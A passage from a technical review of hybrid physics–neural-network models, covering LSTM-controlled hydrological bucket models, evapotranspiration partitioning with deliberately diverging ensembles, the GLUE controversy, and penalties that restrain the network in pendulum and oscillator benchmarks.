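All the models received the same rain and potential evapotranspiration, and were trained to match the same river flow. Their total storage must therefore rise and fall in similar ways, however their stores are connected. In the example with 50 and 150 mm, the two storages have a correlation of 1 because correlation ignores a constant difference. A high correlation is thus evidence that the water balance is about right, but much weaker evidence that the soil store behaves like real soil.

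The seasons raise the correlation further. Soil in Britain is wet in winter and drier in summer, so any reasonable store will follow the same cycle. If a shared annual cycle accounts for 80% of the variance in each of two series, their correlation will be 0.8 even if the rest is unrelated. A referee of the 2024 paper objected that correlation is a weak measure for cyclic data. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues replied that it suited their purpose of comparing the dynamics of the two series rather than their exact values. A stricter test would remove the average seasonal cycle first, much as Tramontana and colleagues removed daily averages from their carbon fluxes.

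The referee also suspected that the soil moisture in ERA5-Land was itself computed. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues agreed, so the check compares one model with another. Feng and colleagues acknowledged the same limitation in the American study's satellite-based evapotranspiration, which its producers calculate from weather and satellite data with a formula.

### Measuring how much the network does

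In *When physics gets in the way*, Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026) looked for a measure that could reveal what the NSE does not show. They reasoned that a perfect physical model needs no daily corrections, so the more the network varies the parameters, the more it is probably compensating for something.

They measured the variation as entropy:

H = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx

where p is the probability density of the values over time. If a parameter is spread evenly over an interval of width w, its entropy is simply log w. A parameter that ranges over the whole interval from 0 to 1 has an entropy of 0. One that stays within a tenth of the interval has an entropy of −2.3, and one that stays within a hundredth has −4.6. Lower values mean less activity, and a perfectly constant parameter would have an entropy of minus infinity.

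Comparing models by the entropy of their parameters is misleading because the models have different numbers of parameters. Three independent parameters that each stay within a hundredth of their range have a joint entropy of −13.8. Adding a useless fourth parameter that hardly moves lowers it to −18.4, so the model with the useless parameter would look better. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues therefore measured the entropy of the LSTM's hidden states, and gave every model in a comparison the same number of them. If adding a physical structure lowers the entropy below that of a reference LSTM without buckets, the structure makes the network's task easier, and if it raises the entropy, the network has to work around the structure.

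They first tried the measure on artificial rivers for which they knew the truth. They took real rain and potential evapotranspiration from five British catchments and calculated the flow from a single store with the rule

Q = S^1.2 / 24

where S is the stored water. They then trained hybrids with right and wrong structures on this flow. All of them reproduced it almost perfectly, so the NSE was no help in choosing between them.

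When the LSTM controlled the correct structure, it kept the parameters almost constant and recovered their true values. When the structure also contained an unnecessary threshold, the LSTM set the threshold to zero, which restored the correct model. When the store instead used the simpler rule Q = S/k (plus an overflow), the LSTM lowered k at high flow and raised it at low flow. This is because the simpler rule matches the true one only if k equals 24/S^0.2, which is about 15 when the store holds 10 mm and 9.6 when it holds 100 mm. Someone reading these values might conclude that the catchment's drainage properties change with time, but the true rule was the same every day and the model lacked its exponent.

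The correct structure had the lowest entropy, followed by the one with the extra threshold. Both had lower entropy than the LSTM without buckets, while the simpler store and a chain of two such stores had higher entropy. The test was favourable, however, because the artificial flow contained no measurement errors. With real data, errors in the rainfall can also make a network vary the parameters of a good model.

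### What the network did to the British models

The LSTM without buckets had the lowest hidden-state entropy in 91% of the 671 British catchments, so the physical structures usually made the task harder. The SHM hybrid had the lowest entropy in only 8 catchments. The median was −151 for the LSTM alone, −128 for the nonsense hybrid, −113 for the SHM hybrid and −111 for the single-bucket hybrid. Each network had 64 hidden states, which can range from −1 to 1. If the states varied evenly and independently, these medians would mean each state covered a range of about 0.09 in the LSTM alone and 0.18 in the single-bucket hybrid.

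The nonsense hybrid did better than the SHM hybrid on this measure, which seems to count against the measure. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues explained the result by inspecting the parameters at one catchment, number 73014. There the LSTM set k so that the water in the slow first store stayed almost constant, which largely removed the store's delaying effect. It also kept the capacity of the soil store almost equal to the water in it, so by the first formula above, s/smax is about 1 and nearly everything that enters the soil passes straight through. The three stores in the wrong order therefore acted roughly like one store with a delay, which was a reasonable model of that river. The nonsense structure had low entropy because the network could reshape it easily.

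The same happened to SHM, the sensible model. At catchment 73014, the LSTM hardly used SHM's baseflow store and sent most of the water through the fast store, although SHM with constant parameters had already predicted the flow well. The two versions produced similar flow curves, so a hydrologist who read the hybrid's baseflow as the groundwater contribution would have been misled and seen no sign of the error in the predicted flow.

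High entropy is thus a sign that something is wrong with the structure or the data, but low entropy does not show that the network follows the physics. Checking that also requires looking at the parameters and the water in each store. The comparison across all the British catchments is less controlled than the artificial one because the hybrids differed in accuracy on the British catchments.

Álvarez Chaves and colleagues made a single parameter dynamic, β in SHM, and found only a slight gain in accuracy over constant parameters. The entropy was higher than when the LSTM controlled all eight parameters, presumably because the network had to make every correction through β. This restriction does at least make it easier to see where the corrections occur. Another possibility is to penalise the network directly for departing from the physics.

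The nonsense model is useful as a control. Researchers who want to present a high NSE or a correlation with soil moisture as evidence for a hybrid's structure can run the same check on a structure they know to be wrong. In the British case, the wrong structure did almost as well on soil moisture and not much worse on flow, so neither result is strong evidence that a structure is right.

### The case for keeping the buckets

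The LSTM does not always override the physics. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.96 between soil moisture in the SHM hybrid and in SHM with constant parameters. They concluded that the network can operate a well-tested structure consistently. The water balance probably accounts for part of this agreement, but the soil store remained recognisable.

The parameters also behaved plausibly in some catchments. In catchment 15016, for example, smax and β rose in dry periods and fell in wet ones, so more water passed through wet soil, and the baseflow store drained faster in the wet season. But in catchment 9002, most of the parameters fluctuated rapidly, and the LSTM raised the NSE from 0.73 to 0.90, four times the gain in catchment 15016. This suggests that researchers should be more suspicious of the physical part when dynamic parameters bring a large gain, since such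 a gain usually means that the network is supplying something the buckets lack.

The hybrid also estimates variables it wasn't trained on, such as soil moisture, without needing extra data. Researchers can also extract soil moisture from an ordinary LSTM by training a small model, called a probe, to calculate it from the hidden states. In earlier work on the same catchments, a probe's estimates had a median correlation of 0.90 with ERA5-Land, better than the hybrid's 0.86. But a probe needs soil-moisture data to learn from, although a simple one needs little. The hybrid's buckets are therefore most useful for quantities that nobody has measured, though estimates of these are also the hardest to check.

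Hybrid models may also be worth keeping for predicting rare floods. In *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025) trained models on American catchments using only years without a flood large enough to be expected once in five years, then tested them on years with such floods. The LSTM was more accurate overall, with a median NSE of 0.75 against 0.71 for a hybrid with sixteen copies of HBV. The hybrid had slightly lower errors for the most extreme floods and could produce higher peaks. This advantage is modest, because the differences were smaller than those between training runs with different random starts.

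The same paper describes these hybrids as interpretable by association. Researchers name a store "baseflow" and connect it to the other stores as baseflow should be connected, but the link between the name and real groundwater may lack rigorous physical support. That description seems fair. The names can suggest to a hydrologist where to look, provided that someone then checks whether the network has left the store's function intact.

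### Constant parameters and the limits of interpretation

If dynamic parameters cause the problem, one could keep the parameters constant and use the network only to choose them. Poudel and Steinschneider (2026), in *An argument for parsimony in differentiable hydrologic models*, did this for 531 American catchments. A simple network without memory used 30 fixed attributes of each catchment to choose one set of parameters for HBV. With a single copy of HBV, the median NSE on years outside the training period was 0.63, compared with 0.67 when an LSTM chose the parameters. With sixteen copies of HBV, both approaches had a median NSE of 0.71.

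Poudel and Steinschneider's LSTM could vary the parameters less than the one in the British hybrids. It could give different parameters for different stretches of weather during training, but it gave a single set for the test. Letting the parameters keep changing in the test did not improve the predictions. Poudel and Steinschneider suggested that the seasonal changes in the parameters, which look like changes in the catchment, may reflect equifinality. They limited this conclusion to their own type of LSTM, excluding models that reset parameters every day in training.

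Constant parameters do not guarantee a physical interpretation either. Poudel and Steinschneider shuffled the attributes, so that each catchment received the soils, climate and topography of another. For the network without memory, this barely reduced accuracy in the training catchments in new years, with median NSE falling from 0.71 to 0.68. The network could still use the shuffled attributes to identify each catchment. In catchments it had not trained on, accuracy fell from 0.63 to 0.47, but a network that received only latitude and longitude scored 0.62 there. The real attributes may therefore have mainly indicated location. A learned relationship between clay content and fast runoff, for example, could be spurious, arising because clay soils and particular climates occur in the same regions.

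In the public review of *An argument for parsimony in differentiable hydrologic models* in March 2026, Eduardo Acuña Espinoza asked how interpretable such models really are. Sixteen copies of the HBV model have 320 parameters and about 48 to 64 stores, all averaged over a whole catchment. He wondered what one could tell a client on that basis, and said he had once accepted the interpretability argument himself. Poudel and Steinschneider conceded in reply that "claiming full or unambiguous physical interpretability would be an oversell".

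They still argued that the models are partly interpretable, because the models conserve water, their internal states often correlate well with satellite-based estimates, and those states help a forecaster explain an event. The first point is solid, although a single bucket under an LSTM conserves water too. The nonsense hybrid also produced the second kind of evidence, and the third point depends on the states being roughly right. Their better argument is that hydrologists can examine constant parameters with the diagnostic methods developed for ordinary bucket models. In the final paper, published in August, they added that this advantage does not by itself make a model more physically realistic.

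A neural network that resets the parameters each day may be less necessary than the earlier comparisons implied. Xia started from a simple bucket model and, with the help of AI agents, repeatedly looked for errors in its predictions and added physically motivated corrections. The resulting model, published in November 2026, has 14 state variables and 35 parameters per catchment, and no neural network changes the parameters from day to day. Its median NSE on British catchments was 0.863, against 0.869 and 0.862 for two kinds of LSTM. On Australian catchments, which Xia had not used in developing the model, it scored 0.778 against 0.762 and 0.753. Averaging several LSTMs still gave slightly better results than averaging several such models.

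Accuracy is stronger evidence for a model like this, because it has no flexible network that could make up for a missing process. Xia could remove one group of corrections, retrain the model and see how much accuracy it lost, whereas an LSTM would have compensated for much of the loss. But 35 adjustable parameters also leave some room for compensation, and Beven's point that different structures can fit about equally well still applies. A good score on three continents makes these equations a serious candidate for describing how catchments work, but measurements inside the catchments would be a harder test.

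## Evapotranspiration: reporting every split that fits

Land returns 65,000 to 76,000 cubic kilometres of water to the air each year, according to *Eddy covariance-based evapotranspiration partitioning* (Cochran, Wagner-Riddle and Eichelmann, 2026). This flux, called evapotranspiration, has three parts: transpiration through the pores in leaves, evaporation from soil, and interception evaporation, which is the evaporation of rain caught on leaves. Towers like those that record carbon dioxide can measure the total, but nobody can measure the parts directly over large areas.

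The split matters because plants control only transpiration. If they respond to rising carbon dioxide by narrowing their pores, and transpiration falls by 10%, total evapotranspiration falls by 8% when transpiration makes up 80% of it, but by only 4% when it makes up 40%. *Insights into evapotranspiration partitioning based on hydrological observations* (Hassan, Prentice and Liang, 2026) cites a compilation in which estimates of the global transpiration fraction range from 0.24 to 0.90, and reports no consensus on which method is most accurate.

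Cohrs and colleagues dealt with equifinality by adding an assumption that leaves one answer. When the data don't determine a quantity, Gikalo and colleagues instead want the model to show how much that quantity could vary, so they search for splits of evapotranspiration that differ as much as possible and still fit the data.

### The global model H2CM

Gikalo and colleagues worked with H2CM, a hybrid model that Baghirov, Reichstein and colleagues (2026), in *H2CM (v1.0)*, built to reconstruct the recent water and carbon cycles of the whole land surface. It divides the land into cells of one degree and calculates each day's fluxes. Neural networks set the uncertain parameters, and simple equations turn these into flows of water and carbon. For transpiration (T) and soil evaporation (Es), the equations are

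T = fAPAR × ETpot × αT
Es = (1 − fAPAR) × ETpot × αEs

Here fAPAR is the share of photosynthetically usable sunlight that plants absorb, and ETpot is potential evapotranspiration, which the river models also used. The networks set αT and αEs, which lie between 0 and 1.

On a dry day with an fAPAR of 0.6 and an ETpot of 5 mm, an αT of 0.8 and an αEs of 0.3 give 2.4 mm of transpiration and 0.6 mm of soil evaporation. An αT of 0.4 and an αEs of 0.9 give 1.2 and 1.8 mm. The total is 3 mm either way, but the transpiration fraction is 0.8 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. The water balance cannot separate the two cases because it depends only on the total. Photosynthesis does not help much either, because H2CM calculates it by multiplying transpiration by a water-use efficiency set by another network output. Halving transpiration and doubling the efficiency gives the same photosynthesis.

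H2CM's training data include satellite measurements of fAPAR, which limit the split. Under a dense forest with an fAPAR of 0.9, soil evaporation on the same day cannot exceed 0.5 mm, so transpiration must supply at least 2.5 of the 3 mm. Baghirov and colleagues therefore expected fAPAR and the equations to constrain the split. The "observed" total is itself uncertain, because it comes from FLUXCOM-X-BASE, which uses machine learning to extend tower measurements to the globe.

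An earlier test had seemed to support that expectation. In *H2MV (v1.0)*, Baghirov, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained ten copies of H2CM's predecessor, each with different random starting weights and a different selection of regions. They measured how much the copies' estimates of each quantity differed, relative to how much that quantity varied. Transpiration came out as robust, and they concluded that the ambiguity was mainly between soil evaporation and interception evaporation.

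### Close agreement on an open question

The H2CM study contains a warning about such tests. The model has a trainable constant, Q10, for respiration by soil microbes and other non-plant organisms. Across ten copies trained on different regions, Q10 stayed between 1.24 and 1.27, which looks like a precise estimate. Baghirov and colleagues then added a penalty for moving away from 1.5, a value within the published range. Q10 moved to 1.5, and the model's performance stayed qualitatively the same. They acknowledge that a strong penalty may partly explain the exact match but conclude that the data do not determine Q10. A referee in the public review of *H2CM (v1.0)* (2025) had already called the model's global constants "effectively unconstrained by data" and suggested fixing them from independent knowledge.

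In H2CM, the network that calculates base respiration does not receive air temperature, the same exclusion that settled Q10 at Neustift. But the network that calculates plant respiration does receive it, and the observations constrain only the balance of all these fluxes, so plant respiration can probably compensate for a wrong Q10. The base-respiration network also receives net radiation, which tends to rise and fall with temperature.

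Another constant, the strength of carbon dioxide's fertilizing effect on photosynthesis, ranged from 27% to 63% per 100 parts per million across the same ten copies. Comparing the copies therefore revealed that this constant was poorly determined, but not that the other was.

### Training copies to disagree

Gikalo and colleagues trained ten copies of H2CM side by side on the same data in the same order. To the usual loss, which measures the misfit to the observations, they added a repulsion term for each copy:

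repulsion = τ × exp(−r / τ)

Here r is the distance between a copy's transpiration, averaged over all places and days, and that of its nearest neighbour among the other nine. The constant τ, which they set to 0.1, determines how far the repulsion reaches. Two copies 0.05 apart repel each other about 12 times as strongly as two copies 0.3 apart.

With the repulsion term alone, copies could move apart by fitting the observations worse, and a wide range of models that fit poorly would not be evidence of equifinality. The repulsion must therefore not worsen the fit. Adding it to the main loss with some weight does not ensure this, because the fit gets worse whenever the two terms push the network's parameters in opposite directions.

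A known remedy is to remove, before each step, the part of the repulsion that lies along the main gradient, the direction in which the main loss rises fastest. A small step along the remainder moves the copy but leaves the main loss almost unchanged.

This works for plain gradient descent, but H2CM trains with AdamW, an optimiser that takes relatively larger steps for weights whose gradients have been small. Suppose a network has two weights, a main gradient of (1, 1) and a repulsion gradient of (1, −1). Multiplying the matching entries and adding them gives 1 − 1 = 0, so the repulsion would not affect the fit. But if the second weight's past gradients were ten times smaller than the first's, AdamW would make its step ten times larger, and the repulsion gradient would in effect become (1, −10). The sum is then 1 − 10 = −9, so a step that reduces the repulsion raises the main loss.

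Gikalo and colleagues therefore wrote an optimiser, NANO, that rescales the repulsion first and then removes the harmful part. In the example, it turns (1, −10) into (5.5, −5.5), whose entries add to zero. NANO also calculates AdamW's momentum and step sizes from the main gradient alone, so the repulsion cannot disturb them. It limits the length of the repulsion step, because a long sideways step can raise the main loss even when a short one does not. As a useful side effect, the rescaling directs the repulsion towards weights that hardly affect the main loss.

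### How far the copies moved apart

The table compares NANO with ten copies that differed only in their random seeds, and with two existing methods, PCGrad and Bloop, that used the same repulsion term. PCGrad removes the harmful part before AdamW rescales the step, and Bloop does so using a running average of the main gradient. The figures are averages over three repetitions, and a lower loss is better.

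| Training method | Median test loss | Worst test loss | Range of transpiration fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seeds only | 1.919 | 2.130 | 0.031 |
| PCGrad | 1.887 | 2.163 | 0.621 |
| Bloop | 2.135 | 2.429 | 0.340 |
| NANO | 1.876 | 2.034 | 0.491 |

NANO widened the range about sixteenfold, and all its copies had a lower test loss than the worst of the random-seed copies. A better fit to something else could have masked a poor fit to evapotranspiration, so Gikalo and colleagues also compared the copies' mean evapotranspiration. These means varied about as much as those of the random-seed copies, so the repulsion had changed the split between the parts without changing the total.

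If global evapotranspiration is 70,000 cubic kilometres a year, the random-seed copies differ on roughly 2,200 of them and the NANO copies on about 34,000. With only the random seeds, a researcher could have reported the transpiration fraction with a standard deviation of 0.009. Readers would probably have taken that figure for the uncertainty about the world, when it measured how reproducible the training was.

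The random-seed copies probably agree for much the same reason as the hundred Q10 fits at Neustift, which is that they started close together. An untrained network tends to produce mid-range outputs whatever its starting weights, and if fitting the data does not move αT out of that range, it stays there in every copy.

The size of the range depends on which fits count as acceptable. PCGrad gave a range of 0.621, but Gikalo and colleagues discount it because its worst copies fitted no better than the worst random-seed copy. The worst loss was only 1.5% higher, so a slightly more tolerant standard would include the wider range.

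Gikalo and colleagues describe their range as a lower bound, because each copy is pushed away only from its nearest neighbours. They also note that NANO preserves the fit only at each training step, so small errors can accumulate over a long run. They tried only one model and one quantity, and did not test which parts of NANO matter or vary the strength of the repulsion. Training took about 12 hours on ten graphics processors, compared with 9 hours for the random-seed copies.

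The range is also not a probability distribution. The repulsion determines how the copies are spaced, so their average is not a best estimate, and a value that three copies share is no more likely than a value that only one copy has.

### GLUE and its critics

Hydrologists have kept sets of acceptable models for more than thirty years. Beven and Andrew Binley introduced Generalised Likelihood Uncertainty Estimation (GLUE) in 1992. In GLUE, a modeller draws thousands of parameter sets at random, runs the model with each, and scores how well the results match the observations. The modeller rejects the sets that score below a threshold, weights the others by their scores, and reports the weighted range of their predictions. *Equifinality, data assimilation, and uncertainty estimation in mechanistic modelling* (Freer and Beven, 2001) calls the remaining models "behavioural".

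Beven's manifesto shows the results in dotty plots, where each dot is one run, plotted by its value for one parameter and its score. If high-scoring dots appear along the whole parameter axis, the data have not determined that parameter.

Random draws work well for models with few parameters. If half of each parameter's range were acceptable, independently of the others, about one draw in 4,000 would succeed with 12 parameters, and about one in a million billion with 50. A neural network has thousands of weights, so Gikalo and colleagues search by training instead.

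Paolo Mantovan and Ezio Todini argued in 2006 that GLUE is incoherent, because it does not learn from data as probability theory requires. If two parameter sets have Nash–Sutcliffe efficiencies of 0.8 and 0.7, GLUE with that score gives them weights of 53% and 47%, whether the record covers ten days or ten years. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, formal statistics would give odds of about 8 to 1 for the better set after ten days and about 600 million to 1 after a hundred.

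Beven and two colleagues replied in *So just why would a modeller choose to be incoherent?* that formal Bayesian statistics is a special case of GLUE, for modellers who make very strong assumptions about the errors. Hydrological errors rarely justify such assumptions, since a badly recorded storm can distort the modelled flow for weeks. Odds of 600 million to 1 would then be absurd, and the weaker set might do better in the next record. Clark, Kavetski and Fenicia (2012) elaborated their critique of GLUE in *Reply to comment by K. Beven et al*, and Beven and Binley (2014), in *GLUE*, still described the controversy as ongoing.

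The critics have the stronger argument when the data contain information that GLUE's weights discard. The dispute matters less for evapotranspiration, because any rule that compares only totals would score the two splits of the 3 mm the same. GLUE would give Gikalo and colleagues' copies nearly equal weights, and so would formal statistics if their fits were identical.

How to set the threshold remains an open problem. *On hypothesis testing in hydrology* (Beven, 2018) recommends judging models against the estimated errors in the data, which allows a modeller to reject every model. Gikalo and colleagues instead judged copies of H2CM against one another. Their loss adds up the standardised errors for eight kinds of data, so a value of 1.9 means the model leaves roughly a quarter of the variation unexplained on average. If the data are more accurate than that, all the copies may be wrong.

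### The same problem in machine learning

The statistician Leo Breiman described a similar problem in 2001 and called it the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. Choosing exactly five of 30 candidate variables gives about 140,000 possible linear regressions. Breiman noted that many of them usually come within 1% of the best one's error, but the important variables differ from one to the next. Statisticians now call the models within a chosen margin of the best a Rashomon set. In 2019, Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici proposed reporting the least and the most that any model in the set relies on a given variable, which is similar to reporting a range of transpiration fractions.

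In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and a large team, mostly at Google, described this problem in deep learning and called it underspecification. They trained networks that differed only in their random seeds and scored equally well on ordinary test data. The networks' results diverged on harder tests, such as medical images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

They also gave a simpler example with an epidemic model. Early in an outbreak, the growth in cases depends on the infection rate minus the recovery rate, so many pairs of rates fit the first weeks equally well but predict very different peaks. The predicted peaks depended on the distribution from which the fitting procedure drew its starting values. Different seeds can expose equifinality, as they did for the medical images, but how much they expose depends on the arbitrary choice of that distribution.

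### What an ensemble leaves out

Models that all fit the data can share the same error. In the small linear system from the beginning, if nobody measured the confounder, every linear model that fits 10,000 records well gives T an effect close to 2 instead of 1. Repulsion could hardly move the copies apart without harming the fit, and their close agreement would seem to confirm the wrong answer. The range shows only how much the answer can vary given the data and the model's assumptions, so it doesn't reveal errors in those assumptions, such as a missing confounder. It also doesn't reveal errors in H2CM's equations, which all ten copies share.

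A new kind of measurement can narrow the choice among an ensemble's members, which the ensemble cannot do by itself. If an instrument at the site in the earlier example measured soil evaporation of 0.6 mm with an error of 0.3 mm, it would rule out the split with 1.8 mm. Field scientists measure the flow of sap in trunks, the isotopes in water vapour and the evaporation from small patches of soil. Cochran and colleagues note that these methods take time, money and labour, and that extending the results to a whole ecosystem adds considerable uncertainty. An ensemble could make these methods more efficient by showing where its copies disagree most, and so where an instrument would be most informative.

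Researchers can also choose a split by making an assumption about the mechanism, without more fieldwork. Cochran and colleagues found 11 ways of dividing tower measurements into evaporation and transpiration, each with its own assumption. The most widely used methods start from the carbon that plants gain per unit of water lost, adjusted for the dryness of the air. They assume that at some moments, such as after a long dry spell with the leaves still green, nearly all the water passes through plants. Dividing the usual ratio by the ratio at those moments gives the transpiration fraction.

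If evaporation never falls below 20% of evapotranspiration at a site, as may happen in a wetland, a true transpiration fraction of 0.4 is estimated as 0.5. The carbon uptake in the formula is also an estimate that depends on the method used to split the carbon flux into photosynthesis and respiration.

The global studies in Cochran and colleagues' review give an average fraction of 0.573 ± 0.10. Using that as a constraint would narrow a range 0.49 wide to at most 0.2. But the methods behind the figure rest on debatable assumptions, and the scatter among their results may not reflect an error they share.

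Collart, Gall and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained hybrid modelling to predict microbial dynamics and organic matter turnover*, added knowledge to a soil model in which carbon dioxide is the only quantity with a continuous record. They penalised the network whenever the unmeasured parts of the model broke rules from theory or the literature, for instance if microbes fed with sugar did not peak between 15 and 48 hours later. The constrained model outperformed the unconstrained one in all their experiments. But they used the same rules to generate the artificial data for many of those experiments, which can therefore show how much correct rules help but not whether these rules are correct.

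Researchers could use repulsion to test such rules one at a time. If adding a rule to H2CM hardly narrows the range of transpiration fractions, they need not argue about it. If it reduces the width of the range from 0.49 to 0.1, the reported fraction depends mostly on that rule, and researchers should examine the evidence for it most closely.

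## Pendulums and other dynamical systems: restraining the neural network

Reporting every split between equation and network that fits the data gives a range of answers, but many modellers need one. The main alternative to using a causal graph is to choose, among equally good fits, the one in which the neural network contributes least. The scientific equation then explains as much of the data as it can, and the network fits only the rest. Researchers often test this idea on simulated pendulums, where they know the right answer.

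### Known gravity and unknown friction

A pendulum with friction obeys

acceleration = −ω² sin x − αv

where x is its angle from the vertical, v is the speed at which the angle changes, ω² is the strength of gravity relative to the length of the rod, and α is the strength of friction. Suppose a modeller knows the form of the gravity term but not the value of ω², and knows nothing about friction. The hybrid model is

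acceleration = −ω² sin x + g(x, v)

with a network for g. This model is equifinal, like the Q10 model with temperature among the network's inputs. If the network learns −αv + c·sin x, the fit is perfect with ω² + c in place of ω², for any number c.

Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2020), in *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*, proposed a method called APHYNITY. Among all the pairs of ω² and g that reproduce the data, it selects the pair with the smallest g, measured by the average of g² over the recorded states. Write F for the true dynamics, p for the known term and a for its unknown coefficient. A perfect fit requires g = F − a·p, so the quantity to minimise is

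E[ (F − a·p)² ]

This is an ordinary least-squares problem, and its solution is

a = E[F·p] / E[p²]

The penalty therefore gives the coefficient with which the known term alone best approximates the dynamics. The network learns the remainder, whose product with the known term averages zero.

Yin and colleagues prove when such a solution exists and when it is unique. They treat the true dynamics as a point and the physical model, with all its possible parameter values, as a set of points. A solution exists if some point in the set is nearest to the truth, and it is unique if only one point is. Any closed convex set meets both conditions when distance is measured by average squared difference, and so do all the physical models in their experiments. A set with gaps may not meet them. For example, if the physical model were ax, theory allowed a to be only 2 or 3, and the true dynamics were 2.5x,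 both values would leave a remainder of the same size, so the solution would not be unique.

The method integrates the hybrid equation forward in time from the first recorded state and compares the result with the recorded trajectory, so it does not need measured accelerations. The training loss is the size of g plus λ times the trajectory error. After each round, λ increases in proportion to the remaining error, so fitting the trajectory gradually takes priority over keeping g small.

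In the simulated pendulum, the true period was 6 and α was 0.2. A frictionless equation without a network got the period wrong by 13.2% because it could not reproduce the shrinking swing. Adding the network and the penalty reduced the error to 4.0%. The combined model also made far more accurate predictions than a neural network without physics.

In a second system, two chemicals diffused and reacted, and the physical part of the model described only the diffusion. The error in the diffusion rates was 67.6% with the incomplete equation alone, 6.4% with a network added without the penalty, and 2.3% with APHYNITY. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving the model some way to represent the reactions.

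### A unique answer can be the wrong one

Suppose the truth is

y = 2x + x³

and the physical part is a·x, so the modeller hopes to find that a is 2. By the formula above, the penalty gives

a = 2 + E[x⁴] / E[x²]

If x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, E[x⁴] is 1/5 and E[x²] is 1/3, so a is 2.6. If x is spread evenly between −2 and 2, a is 4.4. Each estimate is unique, and more data from the same range would not change it. The mechanism is the same in both cases, but the estimate of a depends on the range of the data.

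Keeping the network's output small favors the wrong split, because the correct one needs a larger output. With a = 2, the network must learn x³, whose average square between −1 and 1 is 0.143. With a = 2.6, it learns x³ − 0.6x, whose average square is 0.023. Yin and colleagues use the size of the network's output to indicate how incomplete the physical model is. In this example, that size understates the missing process about sixfold, because the physical term has absorbed much of it.

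The penalty gives the true parameter when the product of the missing process and the known term averages zero over the data. If the truth were 2x + x², the penalty would give 2 on any range centred on zero, because the product, x³, averages zero there. On data between 0 and 1, it would give 2.75.

Friction nearly meets this condition, so the pendulum is a favourable test. The product v·sin x is the rate of change of −cos x, so it averages zero over a full frictionless swing because the pendulum returns to its starting angle. Friction makes each swing a little narrower, which makes the average slightly negative. For small swings released from rest and recorded until a later peak, the penalty selects a value of ω² that is too low by about α². With the values above, the estimated period would be about 2% too long even with perfect training, which may account for part of the 4% error.

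Other missing forces would cause much larger errors. Suppose the hinge also contains a weak spring that pulls the rod back with a force of −0.5x, and ω² is 1.1. For small swings sin x is almost equal to x, so the penalized fit would include the spring's force in the gravity term and estimate ω² at about 1.6. Fitting only the smallest swings is a useful check in the cubic example, where a falls to 2.15 on data between −0.5 and 0.5. It would not help with the spring, because the estimate would stay near 1.6 however small the swings were.

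The penalty also fails in the earlier system with a confounder, where Y = T + 2Z + noise and T = Z + noise. If the network receives both T and Z, it can learn (1 − θ)T + 2Z, so any θ fits. The average square of that output is 2(1 − θ)² + 4(1 − θ) + 4, which is smallest when θ is 2, but the true effect of T is 1. The penalty therefore gives the same wrong answer as a regression that ignores Z, even though the network receives Z.

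### Penalising overlap

In *OrthoReg*, Richter and Kilbertus (2026) study hybrid models whose equation must also be discovered. The modeller supplies a library of candidate terms, such as x, x² and sin x. A sparsity penalty on the sum of the absolute coefficients removes most of these terms, but also shrinks the coefficients that remain.

Their counterexample shows how this shrinkage undermines the penalty of Yin and colleagues. The truth is the sum of two library terms, each with a coefficient of 1 and an average square of 1, and the product of the two terms averages zero. With a sparsity penalty of weight 0.2 and a penalty of weight 1 on the network's average square, the best solution gives each term a coefficient of 0.8. The network learns 0.1 of each term, and the remaining 0.1 is left as fitting error. The network has therefore relearned part of the equation, even though the library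 could express all of it.

OrthoReg instead penalises the squared average product of the network's output with each library term. In the counterexample, a penalty of this kind with the same weight of 1 gives the same 0.8 and 0.1, but the modeller can make the penalty much stronger without suppressing what the library can't express. As its weight grows, the network's share of the library terms goes to zero and the coefficients rise to 0.9, short of 1 because the sparsity penalty still shrinks them.

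Richter and Kilbertus tested the method on a pendulum with three extra forces that the library did not contain. The table compares the method with a purely symbolic model and with a hybrid that penalises the size of the network's output. The first score measures whether the model selected the right terms, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Score for selecting terms | Terms selected |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic only | 0.43 | 11.4 |
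| Hybrid, size penalty | 0.61 | 6.8 |
| Hybrid, OrthoReg | 0.93 | 3.6 |

In the harder of two tests outside the training conditions, OrthoReg's error in the predicted rates of change was more than a hundred times smaller than that of the hybrid with the size penalty. But its error for trajectories under familiar conditions was about twelve times larger. On a Duffing oscillator, whose restoring force contains a cubic term, OrthoReg improved the selection of terms only slightly, from 0.59 to 0.63.

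These scores measure only which terms the method selects, not whether their coefficients are right. One of the extra forces in the pendulum was 0.15·tanh(v), which is close to 0.15v at low speeds. A network whose output must have no overlap with v can't represent most of that force, so the friction coefficient would absorb it and be about 0.15 too low. Richter and Kilbertus report that the benefit shrinks when the missing process is strongly entangled with the library terms, as it is here. With a fixed physical part a·x and the truth 2x + x³, requiring zero overlap gives 2.6 again, because the smallest remainder is also the one without overlap.

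### Flat minima

Both penalties require the network's output to be added to the equation. If the network instead transforms the equation's output, for example by drawing an image of the pendulum, it is less clear what a small contribution would mean. Takeishi proposes a criterion meant to apply to any architecture, the flatness of the loss around a solution.

The reasoning is that a wrong physical parameter can fit the data only if the network compensates for it precisely. A small change to the network's weights would then spoil the fit, which makes it a sharp minimum of the loss. Sharpness-aware training avoids such minima by finding the small change in the weights that raises the loss most, calculating the gradient there, and using that gradient to update the original weights. Takeishi changes only the network's weights when looking for the highest loss, because a loss that is flat along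 the physical parameter would mean that the data barely determine it. In the pendulum task, changing the physical parameter as well made the error in that parameter ten times larger.

The table shows the average error in the physical parameter over five runs, from three ways of restraining the network.

| Task | Penalty on the weights | Penalty on the contribution | Flat minima |
|---|---|---|---|
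| Pendulum, measured angles | 0.0026 | 0.0004 | 0.0040 |
| Reaction and diffusion | 0.00007 | 0.00013 | 0.00028 |
| Duffing oscillator | 0.134 | 0.187 | 0.013 |
| Pendulum, images | 0.129 | 0.117 | 0.058 |
| Wind tunnel, real data | 0.695 | 0.044 | 0.022 |

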